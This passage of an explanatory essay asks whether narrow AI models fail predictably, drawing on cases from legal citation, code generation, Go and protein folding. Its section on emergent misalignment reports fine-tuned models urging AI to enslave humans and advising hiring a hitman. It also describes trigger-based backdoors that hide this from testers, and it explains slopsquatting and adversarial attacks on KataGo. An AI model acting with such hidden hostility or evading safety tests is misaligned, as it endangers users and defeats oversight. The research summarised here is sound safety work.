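Combining the two kinds of model also reduced wrong citations. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages. But the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

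Demir also compared Qwen3-8B, a small general model, with a version fine-tuned on 10,000 of these legal questions with correct answers. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the test with missing holdings from 43.6% to 74.9%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from about 50 percentage points to about 2, and the AUROC of its "none" probability rose from 0.66 to 0.89. But when the right holding was missing, the fine-tuned model chose a wrong one in 38% of cases, compared with 22% for the original. The original's rate was lower because it answered "none" to most questions, whether or not that was correct. In this case, specialization made the model more accurate and better at signaling its errors, unlike the medical training that left UltraMedical overconfident. However, Demir removed holdings in the same way in training and testing. A real case may be missing because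 a court has overruled it or because it comes from the wrong state, and the test doesn't show whether the model's warnings would still be reliable in those situations.

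## Code models and the side effects of narrow training

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, the programming equivalent of inventing a court case. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers can install with one command, usually from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about storing passwords with code that needs "securehashlib", a plausible name for a package that nobody has written.

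Installing a package that a model has invented normally fails, which is a clear warning. But almost anyone can register an unused package name. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone who knows that a model tends to invent "securehashlib" publishes malicious code under that name, and the next person who follows the model's advice installs it without seeing an error.

Code models are a useful test of specialization because they have the same basic design as general language models but are trained on a larger share of code. One might therefore expect them to be more accurate about which packages exist.

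### Do code models invent fewer packages?

In *We Have a Package for You!*, later presented at USENIX Security, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% didn't exist, and these had 205,474 different names. The share of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for OpenAI's three GPT models and 21.7% for the 13 open models.

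The open models include ten code models and three general ones, so these figures do not cleanly compare code models with general models. The table gives simple averages of the published rates for each model. The JavaScript row omits two code models that specialize in Python.

| Recommended packages that don't exist | Open code models | Open general models | GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.5% | 18.6% | 4.5% |
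| JavaScript | 26.5% | 23.0% | 6.0% |

Among the open models, specializing in code made no difference in Python and may have made things slightly worse in JavaScript, so being general can't explain most of the GPT models' advantage.

Specializing CodeLlama 34B in Python hardly changed how often it invented packages, but it shifted errors between types of task. The original model invented 21.2% of its Python packages, and the specialized version invented 21.0%. The specialized version did better on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow (23.4% against 28.6%) and worse on tasks that a language model had written from package descriptions (19.0% against 15.2%).

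Krishna and colleagues compared six code models with five general ones and measured how often their answers contained at least one invented package. In Python, the code models averaged 30.2% and the general models 14.6%. The researchers nevertheless concluded that there was probably no meaningful difference. The gap was statistically significant only in JavaScript, and it disappeared there when they left out GPT-4o. The general models also tended to be larger, and larger models tended to invent fewer packages. Three of the five general models had at least 70 billion parameters, while five of the six code models had 15 billion or fewer.

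Dracarys, a version of Llama 3.1 70B specialized in code, was the exception among the code models. It invented packages in 2.4% of its Python answers, compared with 25.9% for the original Llama model. However, Nemotron, a general-purpose version of the same Llama model, did so in only 4.8%, so the improvement may not require specialization. The test also used just 13 programming tasks in seven wordings, so a model's behavior on one or two tasks could change its rate a lot.

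General and code models also invented package names at similar rates in Rust, a less common programming language. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found an average of 23.3% for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, and 20.8% for three open code models. These rates aren't comparable with those for Python, because nearly half of the "invented" names were real parts of Rust's standard library that the models had treated as separate packages. The software may have extracted some of the other names incorrectly, since five of the ten most common names are standard Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as "tu32". A wrong name in Rust code is also less dangerous, because Rust downloads a package only if the programmer lists it in a separate file.

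### The same wrong name again

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package name and ran each ten more times. The model repeated 43% of the invented names in all ten runs and never repeated 39% of them. If each name had a 50% chance of reappearing in each run, only about one in 500 would have appeared in all ten runs or in none. Most invented names therefore seem to be either consistently repeated errors or one-off errors.

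The repeat test may overstate how consistently models produce the same package names. In the main experiment, the researchers got most names by asking the model which packages a task or piece of code required, using a setting that makes its answers to the same question nearly identical each time. If they kept that setting for the repeat test, it caused some of the repetition. With the greater randomness of ordinary use, fewer names might appear in all ten runs.

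Even so, many of these errors repeat, so a developer who has seen a model's answer once can often predict the exact name it will invent next time. It is harder to predict which questions will lead a model to invent a name. The models did worse on topics that had become popular within the past year, which makes sense because their training data covered those topics less well. But this is only an average difference, so a programmer can't use it to identify which answer to distrust.

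Predictability also makes this failure more dangerous. An attacker has to register an invented name before a model recommends it to a victim, so the best targets are names the model repeats every time. The attacker can find them by running the same model as the victim. In the 2024 data, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, so knowing which names one model invents was of limited help in predicting another's, for both attackers and defenders.

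Some models could recognize package names they had made up. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether packages from their own answers were valid. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and the code model DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama, another code model, labeled most names valid, so its checks gave little warning of made-up packages.

### Newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five general models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, had a rate of 4.8%, so the old gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have learned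 from them, and the rates on new questions could be higher.

Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so his study can't show whether newer models repeat the same invented names as often. However, all five models invented 104 names in common. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but the published counts imply that they account for 42% of all mentions of invented packages. A filter that blocked only these names would have stopped that share on these prompts. An attacker could also reach users of several companies' models by registering just one of these names.

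There is little sign yet that attackers do this often. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others. The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had contained malware before the registries removed them.

Smaller models still invent far more package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. Retrieval cut the average rate of invented packages in Python across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%. Checking that a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small models running on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

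A broader test, *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), gave 17 models impossible coding requests, such as ones involving fictional packages. The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in whether a model made something up, so one model's errors are some guide to where another will fail. But the models expressed no doubt in two-thirds of the fabrications.

Training a code model to invent fewer packages can also make it worse at programming. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two code models on answers that contained only real packages. The rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama 7B. However, the share of standard programming problems that DeepSeek solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%, while CodeLlama's fell only from 19.6% to 16.4%. A developer who measured only invented packages would have missed DeepSeek's decline.

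### Insecure code and hostile answers

DeepSeek's loss was within programming, but in February 2025 researchers reported a case in which training a model on code changed how it answered questions unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes this work and later experiments.

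Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone permission to change the copy. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions about other subjects, including what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party, how to make money quickly, and what to do about boredom or an unwanted husband. In some answers, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans. It also suggested hiring a hitman for the husband and taking expired medicine to relieve boredom. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. It rated 20%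 of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, meaning contrary to human values, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

Three control experiments help to narrow down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect.
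- The same insecure code also failed to cause it when the user had explicitly asked for flaws, for example to teach a class about security. The flaws alone therefore don't explain it either.
- Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did accept them, but they didn't become broadly hostile.

The second control is the most informative because the code was the same and only the reason for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the intent the examples imply. Giving someone flawed code without a warning implies malice or carelessness, but providing it for a lesson doesn't.

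The model trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so it could pass a safety test that checks only refusals. Betley and colleagues also made models that were misaligned only when a message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. A developer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model extensively and find nothing wrong.

The format of the question matters too. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had seemed unaffected. The researchers also trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers. The original GPT-4o had written these lists under instructions to be "evil and misaligned", and they often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The training data left out those instructions. The resulting model was likewise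 most misaligned when the questions looked like its training examples. Someone who knows the format of the training data can therefore better guess which questions will produce misaligned answers.

### Why the effect spreads

The leading explanation is that the original model already has a general tendency toward malicious behavior. Its broad training data includes text by and about malicious people, and the model may represent what that text has in common in a form that applies to many subjects. Fine-tuning on insecure code could then strengthen this tendency instead of teaching the model only about code.

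Studies of models' internal activity support this. According to Betley and colleagues' summary, *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) separated a model's activity into recognizable features and found that training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers changed how misaligned a model was by adding or subtracting directions they found in its activity. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activity changes the behavior. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows that such changes can produce emergent misalignment without fine-tuning.

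A little algebra shows how a small change could affect so many subjects. One layer of a model multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a table of weights W. The simplest form of a common fine-tuning method, called LoRA, adds the product of two lists, u and v, to that table. The output changes from

Wx to Wx + (v·x)u.

The change always points along u, and only its size, v·x, depends on the input. If v·x is near zero for everything except code, the change stays within code, but if v·x is also large for questions about marriage or politics, the output shifts along u for those too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites earlier work in which one adapter of this kind was enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

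This doesn't explain why training fails to find a change that affects only code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about research on this question, reports that the general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one and is more robust to small disturbances. If so, training would tend toward the general solution even though nobody intended it.

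Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had not had the later training that turns a language model into a polite assistant. It became misaligned too, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on that training.

The effect does not depend on code either. Researchers have produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. Others have used bad advice about law, careers and car maintenance. Most of these datasets are at least partly synthetic, so it is less clear how often mistakes in ordinary training data would have the same effect. In one test, a model trained on incorrect answers written by people became broadly misaligned, but its answers also tended to be incoherent, which users would be more likely to notice.

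According to the Intelligibberish post, researchers asked AI safety experts before running the experiments whether training on narrow harmful tasks would cause broader misalignment, and the experts failed to predict the result. This is one of the few cases where people had to commit to a prediction about a model's failure in advance. Such failures may be easier to predict now. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. The activity also shifted in similar ways on training and test questions, as the leading explanation would suggest. But to make such a prediction, a developer needs access to the model's internals and must already suspect that the training could cause harm.

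### Uneven, often rare and reversible

Emergent misalignment does not seem to be the usual result of fine-tuning. It was nearly absent in weaker models, and even GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to the chosen questions most of the time. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could cause in practice.

A few bad examples may not be enough to cause the misalignment either. In a test that mixed insecure code with harmless examples, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before it appeared. Further training on fairly few harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different narrow field. Developers can also work to prevent it during fine-tuning, for example by suppressing the related internal activity.

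The problem is smaller for these reasons, but not necessarily more predictable. Because models differ, a developer can't rely on a test of one model to clear another. The rate also tended to rise with size in most model families, so the effect could become more common as models improve. A repair is useful only if someone knows the model needs it. If 1% of a model's ordinary answers were misaligned, a developer who read 50 of them would have a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

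Stopping training early isn't a simple solution. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen code model every ten steps while training one version on secure code and another on insecure code. The versions began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps. By then they already differed in how often they wrote insecure code, but the ability to write it was still improving. There was no obvious point at which the model had fully learned the narrow task without being affected elsewhere.

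### Narrow training does not make a narrow model

The insecure-code model was fine-tuned on very narrow data, but it could still discuss marriage, medicine and politics. Fine-tuning changes a model that already has those abilities, and it can affect all of them. Training a model to stay on topic can likewise change how it responds to requests the developer never included in the data. A developer can therefore know every example in the fine-tuning data without knowing everything the training will change.

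A model trained from scratch on one task has no such broad behavior to disturb. If someone trained the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm on deliberately false records, it would produce bad scores, perhaps without any warning. But it would still produce only scores, so it couldn't recommend hiring a hitman. This advantage comes from the design of the whole system, so a developer can't get it by fine-tuning a general model on sepsis records.

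Restricting a general model's output to code doesn't provide the same protection. After fine-tuning, the Qwen base model answered every question with code, so the researchers put their questions inside a web application for it to complete. The version trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers at a high rate, in the text of the program. One output was a command to display the message "join my cult". Betley and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because a line like this is both insecure code and a hostile message.

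## Go programs that lose to a simple encirclement

KataGo is narrow in a way the insecure-code model was not, because it learned a single board game, Go, from scratch and can only choose moves and estimate who will win. It plays far better than any person, but in 2022 researchers found a simple way to beat it nearly every time.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group often decides the game. A circular group is a chain of stones that forms a closed loop, usually with a few enemy stones inside.

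### Why KataGo should be a good case for the claim

KataGo's task has very clear limits. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes Go an unusually favorable setting for building a program with no serious weaknesses.

KataGo also learned by playing more than 50 million games against itself. If a weakness were easy to find, those games should have exposed it and trained the program to defend against it. The program has been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practice with it or use it to analyze their games.

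KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves and applies the network to the resulting positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human once it examines more than about 128 positions per move.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

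Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a stronger version or one with more search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then added a hand-written rule limiting when KataGo could pass. This stopped the attack completely but made KataGo misplay some positions in which passing is the right move. When they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it learned to win by encirclement.

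The new attacker builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a loop of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the loop. Someone who has played for only a few months might see the danger and save the loop, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late.

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
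| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defense. Examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. When Wang and colleagues took five positions from games KataGo had lost and let it examine a billion positions in each, it still chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker loses to amateurs and ranked as a novice on a public Go server. Training it took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, but exploiting the weakness it found takes far less. FAR.AI explains in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method from the attacker's games. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a KataGo bot, the strongest program then available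 on the server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Less skilled players could also beat the programs this way. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, one member pointed to a report that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, had succeeded.

### Counting around a circle

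David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in an online discussion in 2023. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighboring points. To count a group's liberties, such a network could pass a running total from stone to stone. This gives the right count in a straight chain, where the totals stop at the ends, but in a loop they can keep going around and count the same liberties again.

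Suppose a loop of 20 stones has four liberties, and the network passes totals in both directions, one stone per step. After 40 steps, each total has gone around the loop twice. The two directions together then give 16 liberties instead of four, so a group in serious danger looks very safe.

Wu thinks that large loops matter in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. If so, a counting method that fails on loops would still work in nearly all of KataGo's training games, so training would do little to correct it.

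Experiments support part of this explanation. Wang and colleagues edited positions to break the loop while leaving the best move and the safety of every group unchanged. Changing a single stone drastically changed KataGo's estimate of who was winning. This is good evidence that the loop causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties the way Wu describes. Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea, but wrote in the forum thread that it was "definitely" not proven.

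### Three attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers started retraining it in December 2022, beginning 0.08% of its practice games from positions with circular groups. They later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of 400 games against the May 2023 version playing with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same version.

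Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo by training a new attacker against each one. They also tried a more thorough defense of their own. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The table shows how often the new attackers won.

| Defended program | 4,096 positions per move | 65,536 positions per move |
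|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% |

The May 2024 version had more training on circular groups than the December one but did worse. The two faced different attackers, so this doesn't show that the extra training made it weaker. All of these attackers still won by capturing a circular group, though its size or shape varied. A human would find the variants about equally easy to defend against, usually by capturing the small group inside the loop first.

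The nine-round defense also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The final version lost 66% of its games against the version of KataGo it started from. It resisted some attacks better, though. One new attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate any part of the board directly to any other. An attacker still won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 positions per move, again by capturing circular groups, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge such groups. Their transformer was only about as strong as the best human players, and they don't rule out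 that a much deeper one would do better.

In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because circular groups can differ in size, in their number of liberties and in how they interact with other groups, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples. According to KataGo's training site, the project released its first version with transformer support in July 2026 and began using transformers in its main training run in August. Given the result from Tseng and colleagues, the change of design alone is no reason to assume that the weakness is gone, and someone would have to train a new attacker to find out.

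### Describing a failure is easier than foreseeing it

KataGo's weakness is now easy to explain to a beginner, but the researchers who found it did not predict it. They learned of it only after their attacking program had used it, and they had not programmed it to look for circles.

Wu had seen part of the problem earlier. According to his posts in the forum thread, people noticed around 2020 or 2021 that Go programs misjudged circular groups, and he found the same error in three other programs. But nobody knew that an opponent could make KataGo form such a group in almost every game. The error seemed like a rare curiosity, so people knew where the programs failed without realizing that the failure could make KataGo lose to a novice.

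Once the weakness had been clearly described, people could predict some failures. In the forum thread, Wu wrote that the newest KataGo was probably still quite exploitable, and the further-trained attacker proved him right. In the online discussion with Wu, one of the researchers warned that the Chinese program FineArt was probably vulnerable because it misjudged the same positions, and people later beat it with the circular attack. The original attacker had won only 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those results are remarkable for a novice-level player, but they also show that an attack tuned to one program works much less well against another, even if both have the same weakness.

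Even Wu, who knew KataGo best, said he had no idea whether a transformer would have the same problem. Nor could the description have been used to predict a second, unrelated weakness that Tseng and colleagues found in the December 2023 version. Another attacker set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did less well against deeper search. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

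These weaknesses lie inside KataGo's official boundary, because every position was legal and KataGo is built to play legal positions. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so even 50 million training games cover almost none of them. The rules define exactly which inputs KataGo must handle, but they don't show which of those inputs are unlike its training data.

### No warning, and little harm

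KataGo constantly estimates its chance of winning, and a fall in that estimate should warn of trouble. In the games it lost to the circular attack, the estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. In one game, KataGo's group could no longer be saved at move 189, and play continued for another 109 moves.

The passing attack produced an equally bad estimate. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, but KataGo won only 1.2% of those games. The attacker's much smaller network predicted a 98.6% win rate for the attacker, close to the actual 98.8%. The positions therefore contained enough information to predict KataGo's loss, but only the network trained on these unusual games had learned to use it.

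Now that people know about circular groups, an operator could add ordinary software that marks KataGo's estimate as unreliable when a large loop of stones appears, which is easy to detect. This is like sending a recognizable group of difficult queries to a person. The warning would not help with the two-stone giveaway or with any weakness that nobody has found yet.

The advocates of narrow AI are clearly right that a narrow scope limits what a failure can affect. At worst, KataGo can lose a game or give a player bad advice about one. That limit held even though its developers had not foreseen the failure, and it would hold for the next unknown weakness too. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous. Those systems can also be narrow, but they control money and vehicles.

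### Does a deliberate attack count?

One objection is that an attacker used a great deal of computing power to find KataGo's worst positions, which ordinary users don't do. If large loops mattered in one game in 1,000 and KataGo lost all of those games, its overall win rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games may never see the error. The attackers' win rates therefore don't show how often a narrow model will fail in normal use. They are even less useful for estimating how often a sepsis alarm will fail, since patients don't try to mislead it.

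The objection is weaker for Go than for most systems, because looking for an opponent's weak spot is part of the game, whereas disguising an off-topic question as a bank transaction is a misuse of the bank's assistant. Once a weakness is public, the people who encounter it are also no longer a random sample of users. Using only the attacker's game records, Pelrine was able to create a one-in-a-thousand position in nearly every game.

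Even if the attack is a special case, the attempts to repair KataGo show that knowing about a failure may not be enough to fix it. Its developers had a clear description of the error and many example games, and they could generate new training data. Nearly a year and a half after they started the repairs, a new attacker still won more than half of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 65,536 positions per move. A hospital that learns which patients its sepsis alarm misses would find the alarm harder to fix, because it can't generate new cases to train on.

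## Protein and weather models beyond their training data

KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning gave no useful warning in the games it lost. AlphaFold, which Marcus used as an example of a safe narrow tool, gives much better warnings, and weather models tend to err in a known direction. These are the strongest cases for the claim that narrow models fail predictably. But the studies compare the models with experiments, weather records or physics-based software, so, like the sepsis studies, they can't show that a general AI model would do worse.

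### A confidence score for every part of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. It also gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurate that part of the prediction is.

The score is AlphaFold's prediction of another score, LDDT, which researchers can calculate only once an experiment has revealed the protein's real shape. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains the calculation. Researchers take the pairs of atoms that lie within 15 ångströms of each other in the real structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), find the share of predicted distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four shares.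 A distance that is off by 0.7 ångströms passes three of the four checks and contributes 75, while one off by 3 ångströms passes only the last and contributes 25. AlphaFold learned in training to predict LDDT, so it can score a protein that nobody has examined.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* gives the usual reading of AlphaFold's confidence scores: above 90 means very high confidence, and 70 or more moderate to high. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test on 215 proteins whose structures crystallographers had solved with extra experiments, probably because no existing model was close enough to help them interpret their data. AlphaFold's predictions were close enough for 208 of the 215.

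Low pLDDT scores can also identify disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape and occur in many proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that low pLDDT picked out disordered residues on a standard benchmark with an AUROC of 0.90, about as well as the leading programs built for that purpose. Identifying disorder isn't quite the same as detecting errors, because a disordered stretch has no single correct shape, but it helps a biologist decide which parts of a prediction to ignore.

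The score can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* found that AlphaFold had predicted at least some regions scoring below 70 mostly correctly. Such mistakes lead biologists to do some unnecessary checking. A high score in a disordered region is more of a problem. *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* found confident scores for 14.3% of the about 3.5 million residues in human proteins that another program had classed as disordered.

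Many of those confident predictions may be right under some conditions. *DisProt in 2024*, which describes a database of disordered proteins, gives the example of calsequestrin-1. This protein is disordered alone but folds when it binds calcium, and AlphaFold predicts the folded form. The confidence score doesn't show that the shape depends on calcium, so a biologist studying the protein without calcium could wrongly assume it is folded.

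### Invented structure

AlphaFold 2 also predicts structure in regions where there may be none. *Fold or flop* examined 273 proteins that had experimentally confirmed disorder but no known structure. The most common false structure was a long helix. In the worst group of predictions, up to 80% of the residues known to be disordered were predicted to have structure. The usual quality scores, including AlphaFold's own, couldn't distinguish these false structures from real ones, but a purely geometric check that counts each residue's neighbors could.

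AlphaFold 3, introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), is less narrow than AlphaFold 2 because it also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. It uses diffusion, starting from random atom positions and removing the noise step by step. According to the review *AlphaFold 3*, this process can remove real disorder as if it were noise, producing a compact shape that is false. AlphaFold 2 usually drew disordered regions as loose ribbons or helices, which an experienced user could recognize. AlphaFold 3's false structures look more like real protein, so users can no longer rely on appearance to spot them, but their pLDDT is usually well below 50, which still signals that the prediction is unreliable.

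To address this, the developers trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from an older AlphaFold model that leaves disordered regions stretched out, as *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition* explains. The broader model thus had to learn from a narrower one how to show its uncertainty. But the two models also differ in design, so the invented structures may result from AlphaFold 3's design rather than its breadth, as with Whisper's decoder.

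It isn't clear how often AlphaFold 3 still invents structure in disordered regions. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* cites 22% of disordered residues. That figure may come from *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025), which counts as hallucinations both invented structure and the opposite error, predicting disorder where a protein has structure. If so, the rate of invented structure alone is below 22%.

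### Distance from the training examples

Drug researchers often need to know where a small molecule, such as a candidate drug, will bind to a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark first released in 2025. It contains 2,600 protein–molecule complexes whose structures became public after the cutoff date for the models' training data.

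The researchers measured each complex's similarity to the closest training example. They multiplied the fraction of the binding pocket that the two complexes share by the overlap between the molecules' shapes and chemical features. If a training example matches 80% of the pocket and its molecule overlaps by half, the similarity is 40 out of 100. A prediction counted as correct if the molecule was within 2 ångströms of its real position and most of its distances to the protein were right.

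All four models did worse as similarity fell. The table shows the results from *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) for the least familiar complexes, those with similarity below 20. Each model made 25 predictions per complex.

| | Correct, highest-confidence prediction | Correct, average of all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 21.8% |
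| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 18.0% |

AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules correctly on an older benchmark, PoseBusters, according to *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025). That test used a looser definition of success, but similarity to the training data probably accounts for much of the gap, since Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the PoseBusters complexes had a similarity score above 50.

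The unfamiliar complexes are not inherently harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the protein's true shape, it did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data. A crude method that copied the molecule's position from the nearest training example also came close to AlphaFold 3 on the most familiar complexes. Both methods used information a chemist wouldn't have, so they aren't practical alternatives, but their results make memorization a good explanation for the models' better performance on familiar complexes. Boltz-2 learned from structures released up to June 2023, nearly two years later than Boltz-1's. The additional data made some unfamiliar complexes familiar, but Boltz-2 did no better on those that remained unfamiliar.

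So a single number, measured against the training data, shows roughly where these models fail. Nothing in the speech or sepsis cases was as good a guide to where failures would occur. But Škrinjar and colleagues calculated the number from the molecule's real position, which a chemist who needs the prediction doesn't know.

Simpler measures are available beforehand, but they can mislead. Among complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40, the protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence with the closest training example, so a chemist who checked only the protein would have thought these cases familiar. The right measure of distance also depends on what the model is predicting. For predictions of how strongly a molecule binds, *MIRAGE* (2026) found that familiarity with the protein's family predicted accuracy, while similarity between molecules did not.

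*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) applies the similarity measure to each predicted position instead of the real one, which requires no experiment. However, a high score then shows only that the prediction is close to a training example, and the prediction may be right or wrong.

The models' confidence is a weaker guide here than pLDDT is for single proteins. In the table above, picking the most confident prediction helps two models a little and doesn't help the other two. *Pyrite* (2026) likewise found that the confidence of three public models barely beat chance at ranking positions for the same molecule. Confidence is more useful for comparing different complexes. When half the predictions were right, a confidence cut-off correctly sorted 70% to 90% of Boltz-1's, but less than 75% for each of the other three models. The best cut-off ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix,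 so a score of 0.9 suggests a right prediction from Chai-1 but a wrong one from Protenix, much as a sepsis score of 20 meant different things in different hospitals.

Agreement among repeated predictions may be a better sign of accuracy. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tested this on 2,371 of the same targets, with 25 predictions from each model. A chemist can check agreement without knowing the correct position, but a model that has memorized a wrong position could repeat it in all 25 predictions.

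### Binding sites that should no longer bind

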